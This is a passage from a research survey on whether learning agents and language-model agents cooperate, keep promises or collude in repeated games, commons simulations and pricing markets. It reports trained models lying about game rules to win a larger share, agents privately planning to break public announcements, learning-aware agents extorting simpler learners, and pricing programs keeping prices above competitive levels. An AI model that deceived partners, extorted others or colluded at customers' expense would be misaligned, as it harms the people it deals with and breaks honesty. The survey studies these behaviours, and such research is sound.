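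The agents in this experiment learned to cooperate from their own rewards, but the designers had provided truthful public records and a free choice of partner. The payoffs also helped, because a cooperator chosen by a cheat earned 0 rather than losing points. Random experimentation mattered too. Agents that did too little never got beyond defection, and those that did too much cooperated less in the end.

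Reputation records raised cooperation much less when agents could not choose their partners. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, paired ten Q-learners at random and showed each agent its partner's reputation. A central authority assigned reputations by stern judging, a rule that works well in theory. When the benefit of helping was five times its cost, an evolutionary model predicted about 70 percent cooperation, but the Q-learners mostly defected and ignored reputations. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

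A good reputation helps an agent only if others respond to it, and at the start of training none do. The agents must also agree on what the labels mean. A population that helps partners labelled "bad" and refuses those labelled "good" can cooperate just as well as one that does the reverse, but a population split between the two conventions can't.

Anastassacos and colleagues found two ways to get learning agents to cooperate. The first was to replace 20 percent of the population with fixed agents that helped only partners in good standing. The remaining agents learned from their own rewards to do the same. The second was to change each agent's reward to include partial credit for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. With this credit, the population needed only 5 percent fixed agents for cooperation to reach at least 90 percent.

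Cooperation was much harder to achieve when the agents also had to assign the reputations. They earned nothing for judging accurately, and the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time, even when half the population had fixed behavior. Adding the extra reward raised this to 80 percent. A marketplace that leaves ratings to self-interested agents would face the same problem.

Some models in which reputation seems to produce cooperation build a concern for reputation into the agents' reward. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied Clean Up, a game in which five players collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Selfish learners generally fail at this game because each does better by letting the others clean.

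McKee and colleagues therefore added a penalty to each agent's reward, based on the difference between how much the agent has cleaned and the group average. The penalty is between 2.4 and 3.0 times the difference when the agent is below average, and between 0.16 and 0.20 times the difference when it is above. The penalty for being below average is thus about fifteen times the penalty for being above it by the same amount.

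Agents that could identify one another cleaned more than anonymous ones and tended to take turns at the river. Groups of human volunteers showed the same pattern, which supports the model as a description of people who already care about their standing. The result provides little evidence about whether an agent rewarded only for apples would learn to care about its standing. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) built reputation into the learning rule, where it determines how much an agent weights different sources of information.

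### Anticipating what the other agent will learn

Another approach addresses the cause of defection directly, by having each agent account for its partner's learning. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA). An ordinary learner calculates how a small change in its own policy would affect its reward if its partner's policy stayed the same. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next update and calculates how changing its own policy would alter that update. For example, if the buyer becomes more likely to retaliate, the supplier's next update moves the supplier towards honesty, which benefits the buyer. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat.

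LOLA agents seek only their own reward, but their designers tell them how the partner learns and give them access to its internal parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for this access. Its agents observe many games in a row while a simpler partner learns from them, so they can discover by trial and error how their behavior changes the partner.

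The learning-aware agents first discovered extortion of the kind Press and Dyson had described. They steered ordinary learners into cooperating while taking most of the gains themselves. When two learning-aware agents then trained against each other, neither could extort the other, and both moved towards cooperation. In a mixed group, they cooperated with one another and extorted the simpler agents. But in a group of only learning-aware agents, all of them defected because no agent could observe another one learning.

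The same analysis explains when LOLA agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues found that they did so if they looked only a few of their partner's learning steps ahead. If they looked further ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents could learn to cooperate through standard reinforcement learning, without a special model of the partner. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. They had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. The learners came to cooperate with one another under two learning algorithms.

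Weis and colleagues traced the process in separate experiments. An agent trained against varied opponents learned to identify the strategy it faced and adapt to it during the game. An opponent could exploit this agent by steering how it adapted, and a new agent trained against it learned to extort it. Two extorting agents trained against each other then pushed each other towards cooperation, although with one of the algorithms some pairs later went back to defecting.

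Both the variety of opponents and the uncertainty about which one they faced were necessary for the agents to cooperate. The agents learned to defect when the fixed strategies were removed, and also when a label told them at the start whom they were playing. An agent given this label does not need to adapt to its opponent's behavior, so the opponent cannot influence it.

This is the best evidence here that an agent's own reward can produce cooperation without a built-in preference for it. Agents that trade with many unfamiliar parties may well face similar conditions. But these agents had small networks and played a two-player game, and they learned to get as much as each opponent would allow. They mostly defected when they recognised an opponent that did not use a reciprocal strategy like tit for tat. For a trading agent, a customer who never complains would be such an opponent.

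### Language models trained on their own rewards

Unlike these agents, language models start with human habits of cooperation, learned from text and earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive further training on outcome rewards. They trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, each to maximize its own score in three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games.

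Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, separates honesty from cooperation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, the other at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. They average 50 points each per round if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, but 27.5 if both demand all ten, which splits the coins equally.

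After training, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Honest messages did not reduce their share, because the other player was going to demand everything regardless. Piche and colleagues then used the same kind of reward to train a model against a fixed partner that did respond to messages, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at a low reasoning setting. This model learned to lie sometimes about the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the smaller share in response.

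To produce cooperation, Piche and colleagues added a term from a method called Advantage Alignment to the training rule. The term strengthens actions that help the partner when the model has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The resulting behavior resembles tit for tat. Two models trained this way averaged about 42 points in Trust-and-Split, and a selfish learner facing one of them learned to cooperate, as in the Coins experiment.

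The designers contributed a great deal here through a training rule that uses the partner's rewards as well as the model's own. A company training an agent to deal with other firms would not normally have access to those firms' rewards. Even with this rule, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. Training against older versions of the same model, without the added term, also produced greedy models. These opponents may be too similar to one another, because when a model is becoming greedy, most of its earlier versions are greedy too.

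### Learning to keep prices high

Selfish learners can also cooperate at their customers' expense. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. Each program had access to recent prices, and its only reward was its own firm's profit. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price.

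Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices gradually climbed back. The forced price cut lost money overall, so the programs seemed to have learned to deter each other from competing.

Later work casts doubt on whether the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) confirms that a one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but it also calculates that the best possible departure from each pair's pricing pattern would raise profits by 17.5 percent on average. Prices stay high because neither program tries such a departure. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learners can sustain high prices without any punishment, so a regulator that looks only for retaliation would miss some cases.

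This helps explain why Q-learners can keep prices high when they often fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the pricing experiments, the Q-learners typically experiment less and less until each faces a nearly fixed rival. By then, they are unlikely to find any profitable price cut they have missed. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports earlier work in which Q-learners that kept experimenting enough did not collude.

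Other pricing programs seem to learn real deterrence. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learner that punishes a price cut for one period and then returns to the high price, so a rival is better off colluding. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer type of learner that can reach collusion within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of simulations, learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from undercutting was typically only hundredths of a percent.

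These are simulations of simple markets, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in real pricing. But *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study of filling stations that found pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too.

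## Language-model agents sharing a resource or a public good

Piche and colleagues trained language models on the games they then played. Most developers instead take a finished model and describe the task in a prompt, so the agent's behavior depends on its earlier training and its own reasoning. Researchers have put such agents into groups that share a renewable resource or contribute to a common project. Success in these groups is hard to interpret because the agents may be willing to give something up for others, may have calculated that restraint will leave them better off, or may divide everything equally out of habit. Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that takes all the fish from a lake may be greedy or may have misunderstood how quickly the fish recover.

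### Five agents and one lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation of a common-pool resource. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and shows everyone the catches, which the agents then discuss in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a pasture and factory owners on a river.

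If all five agents catch 10 tons each, 50 tons remain and double back to 100, so the group can do this every month. If one agent instead catches 30 tons in the first month while the others catch 10 each, only 30 tons remain, and the stock recovers to 60. The group can then take only 30 tons a month, or 6 tons each, without shrinking the stock further.

The greedy agent gains 20 tons at once, then loses 4 tons in every later month. It breaks even after five of those months and is behind from then on. It ends the year with 96 tons instead of 120, and each of the others ends with 76. With an unlimited number of months, the extra catch benefits the agent only if the discount factor is below about 0.83.

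But this assumes that the group leaves the lake at 60 tons. If each agent instead catches only 2 tons in the second month, the stock returns to 100, and the greedy agent finishes the year with 132 tons while the others have 112. The greedy agent therefore gains from overfishing if everyone shares in a quick repair. To cancel that gain, the others would have to get it to catch nothing for two months. In GovSim they can only try to persuade it, or overfish in return and hurt everyone.

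### Which groups kept their fish

Piatti and colleagues ran each of fifteen models five times in each of the three versions. The table shows the five most successful models. An agent that took the sustainable share every month would collect 120 units.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
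| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |

Small models such as Llama-3-8B always used up every resource in the first month, before their first chance to talk, and got about 20 units each.

Discussion helped the groups that lasted long enough to have one. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four best models, overuse rose by 22 percent. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. They used about 54 percent of their messages to negotiate, 45 percent to share information or propose solutions, and only 1 percent to excuse or punish someone's conduct.

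These agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a newcomer joined that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average total per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Misunderstanding or greed

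Much of the failure in GovSim came from the models' poor understanding of the situations they faced. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate problems about the same situations. A model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable amount when acting alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long its groups survived. Even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time in this test, so they relied heavily on discussion to find the limit.

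Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and the average total rose by 29 units.

That sentence gives the agents the sustainable limit as well as a moral reminder. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and added new models. Without the sentence, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month. With it, they lasted all twelve months and collected exactly 120 tons each, the most that sustainable fishing allows. The sentence may have made the agents more considerate, but it also gave them the result of a calculation they had been getting wrong.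 Testing a version of the prompt with the moral question but no number would separate the two effects.

In mixed groups, a better-informed majority could supply the same information. When one GPT-4o-mini agent shared the lake with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the others explained the problem, and the fish stock lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted the year in one run out of three, and with three, it never lasted past the first month. Ignorance did not fully explain the overfishing, since in one conversation the GPT-4o-mini agent admitted that it had taken 20 tons to get ahead.

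Curvo and colleagues then replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and removing it takes effort. The mathematics is the same, but nearly every model now kept the house liveable for twelve months, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which had both emptied the lake immediately. Some agents suggested taking turns, which none had done at the lake. The agents seem to have drawn on human habits about household chores, since calculating from the payoffs would have given the same answer in both settings.

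Copies of one model can also fail because they reason alike. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must act at the same moment without talking. If each tries to predict the others, it mostly reproduces its own reasoning, and all of them may pick the same target or all give way. Yuan and colleagues instead told each agent to work out from the shared situation how the team should divide the work, then take the part that fits its publicly known role. In GovSim, agents given this instruction achieved a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that had the same information but tried to predict one another, so some of what looks like greed is a failure to coordinate.

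### When the resource becomes scarce

More recent models can manage a shared resource when there is enough for everyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model played households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each had a private battery and could draw on a shared reserve that renews itself, fastest when partly full. The agents could not communicate and were instructed to keep their own electricity running.

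All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, the agents' requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could renew. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the average reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest, which later left the same agents with less electricity.

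Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested households would do under the same rules. With a discount factor of 0.95, such households would sustain the reserve. The models depleted it, much as self-interested players who care less about the future would, so they needed more foresight rather than more kindness. This complicates the argument that honesty and cooperation pay, because restraint did pay here and agents instructed to protect their own supply still failed to show it.

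### One agent with more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varies how much agents can take and the order in which they choose. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In another version, the king tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

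| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Groups of equals did much better than in GovSim, partly because they had less temptation to take from the pool. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, while every $3 left in the pool pays each of the four agents 75 cents. Taking $3 therefore gains an agent only 25 cents in that round and costs the other three a total of $2.25.

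The king also earns more over time by taking less. Suppose the three others take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns $20 and the pool recovers fully, so it can earn the same next round. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 and the game ends, so it gains $5 now but gives up $20 in every later round. When GPT-4o-mini played the king, it took 96 percent of what was left on average, and the pool collapsed in the first round.

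Ignorance does not easily explain this failure. Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the most at once and a sustainable strategy that earns more over several rounds, and they chose the sustainable strategy 92 to 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also scored 100 percent on a test of sustainable amounts, but evidently did not act on those answers in the game.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

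Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025, two groups of researchers found that these models often contribute less than other models to a public good, which is a project that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a four-player game played once. The game doubles all contributions and splits them equally, so each player gets back half of its own contribution. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent after fifteen reasoning steps. The model generated these steps itself from the original prompt, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model adding a selfish goal as it generated the steps, rather than from thinking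 harder about the same goal.

Li and Shirado also compared standard models with reasoning versions from the same company. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of a single game.

| Standard model and reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
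| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every model family, but Claude's cooperation barely fell and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, so how a company trains its models evidently matters too. In a game played only once, defecting earns a player more whatever the others do, so a model that defects after reasoning has made the correct choice if its aim is to maximize its own payoff.

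That calculation lowered group earnings in repeated play. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but GPT-4o then contributed less and everyone's earnings fell. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that they would play again. The argument for cooperation requires agents to weigh the future, and the o1 agents had little reason to do so.

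In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. At the start of each round, agents chose between a group with no sanctions and one where members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target.

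The standard models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and almost all but GPT-4o-mini joined the group with sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. Its stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff without sanctions. Yet the o1-mini agents earned 597 tokens each over the whole game, compared with 721 for the GPT-4o agents.

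One version of o3-mini was an exception among the reasoning models. It contributed about 11 tokens each round and never free-rode, whatever the others did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as rigid rule-following.

Even the successful groups sustained cooperation differently from people, who had punished more often than they rewarded. Every model mostly rewarded. Because the recipient of a reward gains exactly what the giver loses, models that reward each other equally end up where they started. A free-rider among them would miss some rewards but face little of the punishment that deterred people in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

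### What changes with newer models

Later tests did not consistently find the sharp contrast between generous standard models and selfish reasoning models. In Borah's game of equals, the reasoning model o3 kept the pool from running out in every run, although o4-mini did so in only two of five. Even a selfish agent has reason to limit what it takes from a shared pool, because it will need the pool next round. It had hardly any selfish reason to contribute in the public-goods games.

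DeepSeek-V3 fits this explanation well. It cooperated in only 3 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but kept the lake at almost its full yield for twelve months in every run by Curvo and colleagues.

Newer reasoning models also respond strongly to how their partners treat them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in repeated games. The models cooperated 91 percent of the time with partners that played generously and 18 percent with those that played extortionately. Their partners' emotional displays had no overall effect. This behavior is much closer to the conditional cooperation of repeated-game theory than o1-mini's free-riding was. However, an agent in these games can respond to its partner directly, while an agent that stops contributing in a large group punishes everyone.

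Models also don't seem to be converging on cooperation as they improve. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. Its games include four kinds of prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games.

### When the decent choice costs money

An agent that cooperates only for profit should stop when cooperation is no longer profitable. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and two-player public-goods games. In the main experiments, the other player always cooperated or always defected, whatever the model did, so cooperating only cost the model money.

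Some games had neutral wording, and others had a moral setting in which the players were business partners who had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, rival AI companies that could violate their users' privacy, or manufacturers that could choose a cheaper but more harmful cleaning product.

The moral settings made every model cooperate more, but by very different amounts. Cooperation rose from 20 to 68 percent for GPT-4o and from 33 to 76 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B reached only 15 and 8 percent. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, reached 47 percent, well above the standard models Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the two models tested with reworded prompts, cooperation changed by only about 2 percentage points on average.

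So some models give up money when a situation calls for decency, and repeated dealings cannot explain why. This willingness is separate from competence. GPT-4o-mini had the highest moral score of the nine models, but it was also the model that emptied the lake in the first month.

All the models behaved worse when low earnings could end the game for them. Most were also more honest with a contract partner than careful about users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the contract made the players partners, while the privacy setting made them rivals. If so, an agent's good conduct towards a business partner is a poor guide to how it will treat outsiders, who cannot retaliate and may never find out how they were treated.

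### Contributions that ignore the stakes

A model can also contribute its share without responding to the incentives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability p, which they know in advance.

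If every player pays 2 units each round, the group meets the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything. That is 36 units at a risk of 10 percent, so the group does better by not paying, and 4 units at 90 percent, so it does better by paying. The two options are equally good at 50 percent. When the risk is zero, a contribution reduces the player's own payoff and benefits nobody.

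Huynh and colleagues ran groups of six identical models at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100 percent. A group that made the best choice at every level would average 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Units paid at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
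| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, whether or not this was worthwhile. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at a risk of 90 percent and never at 10 percent. Qwen's groups fell just short of the target because almost every player contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

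Paying at zero risk looks like a habit of paying an equal share, rather than generosity or good calculation. The instructions partly explain it, because the basic prompt never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10 percent. Extreme caution could explain that choice, since a disaster leaves a player with nothing. Under the same instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

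When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the strategy with the higher payoff and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. Borah's kings also failed to act on their correct answers, but they took too much, whereas these agents contributed too much.

The models partly adjusted to their partners. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted players that never contributed, always contributed 2 units, always contributed 4, or copied the group. The models played the exact best response in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 that response was to contribute the equal share. Qwen and Grok contributed another 11 or 12 units per game after the target had become impossible to reach.

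A habit like this makes a model easy to cooperate with but does little to protect it against a partner with different habits. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but when one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

These are mostly cheaper models that companies might deploy in large numbers, and the Qwen and Grok versions don't use extended reasoning. The results are weaker evidence about the most capable models, which may be better at acting on a correct calculation.

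### Which agents spread when others copy high earners

If users copy whichever agents earn the most, even habits that involve no reasoning can spread or die out. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using their models' measured payoffs and the copying rule from the evolutionary models. Every player in a game faces the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, unless disaster is certain and everyone loses everything. When the whole population was one group of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90 percent, the models that copying favoured reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random.

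In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly an equal share. A Qwen player still outearned the others in its own group, but its groups often failed, and the comparison now included players in groups that succeeded. Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategies need a large population for the same reason. The winner changed, however, when earnings had only a weak effect on copying or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models.

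In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, including a public good and a shared resource. Half the prompts asked for a selfish approach and half for a collective one. Each model then turned its strategies into code, which let the researchers run games with up to 256 players. In a simulated population of 512 users who tended to copy higher earners, selfish strategies came to dominate in the larger groups, and total earnings were low.

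The payoffs in the public-goods game help explain this. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, which is 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing is therefore almost twice as large in the bigger group, at about 0.97 units instead of 0.5. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, and could not single out a free-rider. Copying high earners is therefore more likely to favour fair contributors when a large population works in many small groups than when hundreds of anonymous agents share one resource.

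## Language-model agents and promises, lies and reputation

Most of the games in the previous section measured how much an agent took or gave, not whether it told the truth. To test honesty, researchers have let language models say what they will do and compared that with what they then did. In some experiments, they also let other agents find out whether a model had done what it said.

Models react to how others treat them. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 never cooperated again in a repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected even once. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, although the payoffs were the same. This effect of wording complicates every experiment of this kind, because an agent that lies may be responding to the payoffs themselves or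 to an instruction in its prompt to consider only payoffs.

### Private plans and public promises

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a group of five agents in rounds with three stages. Each agent first writes a private plan of what it intends to do and tell the others. The agents then announce their actions in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own. Finally, each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its real action. The announcements don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. After the round, each agent learns what the others did and gives each of them a trust score from 1 to 5, which goes into the prompt for the next private plan.

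The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups of five copies of one model. Each figure covers twenty runs of ten rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill: order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the cost equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Bar: going is fun only if at most two of the five go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Lake: catch up to 5 fish each, but nobody gets any if the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
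| Volunteer: everyone loses 5 unless somebody gives up a gain of 1 | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public good: contribute up to 5 tokens to a pool that grows by half | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Joint project: the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Llama kept nine out of ten announcements in the lake game and almost none in the bar game. Claude kept all its announcements in the joint project, where all five players do best if everyone makes a full effort, but broke most of them in the volunteer game. The models were told to maximise their own outcome in every game, so these differences come from the games and from how each model understood them.

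When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to do so. The private plan already contained the deviation in about 79 percent of cases across all the groups in the table, and in more than 99 percent for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the shared-bill game. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, at only 4.5 percent, where it mostly announced what it had planned and then changed its plan after hearing the others.

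The experiment may have encouraged some of this planning. The agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Poje and colleagues in which private deliberation made models more deceptive. The model also writes its plan on request, so the plan may not show how the model reached its decision.

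### Honest defectors and dishonest cooperators

In the shared-bill game, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than the cheap one and adds 6 to the bill. A diner who orders it pays only 1.2 of that and so gains 3.8, while the other four each pay 1.2 more. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one.

The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. The Claude agents did the same in the first round. After that they still ordered the expensive dish but mostly said so, and they also earned 2.00. The Llama agents, which broke their word most often, announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. They were the most cooperative group and earned the most, at 2.99 each.

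In the public-good game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last, but they became honest in different ways. By the last round, the GPT-5.2 agents were announcing that they would contribute almost nothing and doing so, while the Claude agents were contributing about 2 of their 5 tokens. These contributions can be calculated from average earnings, which in this game equal 5 plus half the average contribution.

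In four of the six games, the model that broke the fewest announcements earned the most. In the other two, the shared bill and the volunteer game, the top earner was the model that broke the most. This is weak evidence that honesty pays, because three models are too few to separate the effect of honesty from that of skill at the game. In the lake game, for example, the Llama agents did well because they caught about 2 fish each, safely below the limit, and they would have earned the same if they had announced nothing.

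### What changed after the first round

Averaged over all games and models, agents broke 70 percent of their announcements in the first round, 50 percent in the second and 44 percent in the tenth. The rate fell by at least ten percentage points in ten of the eighteen game-model combinations and rose by at least that much in only one, GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game.

In the first round of the volunteer game, 60 percent of the Claude agents and 98 percent of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did in any of the twenty runs, and everyone lost 5. Each agent had left the sacrifice to others that were reasoning in the same way. The agents learned from that round, and somebody volunteered in most runs from the second round on.

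This improvement fits the argument that repeated dealings favour honesty but doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues had no comparison group without memory or trust scores. An agent might stop lying because a bad record hurts it, or because it has seen that nobody believes the announcements and a lie no longer gains anything. The prompts also didn't include the number of rounds or, before the first round, any mention of a second. Agents therefore had little reason to protect a reputation at the start, which may explain why so much of the lying happened then.

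### Who lost in mixed groups

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent in a group with four copies of a different model. The table gives results from the shared-bill game when the lone agent announced first.

| Lone agent and the other four | Lone agent's earnings | Others' average earnings | Lone agent's false announcements | Others' false announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 47% | 79% |
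| Llama among Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 55% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 among Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 68% | 88% |
| Claude among Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 55% | 85% |

Llama did worse than the other model in every pairing, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. In that position, a lone Llama agent earned 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and lost 0.10 among Claude agents.

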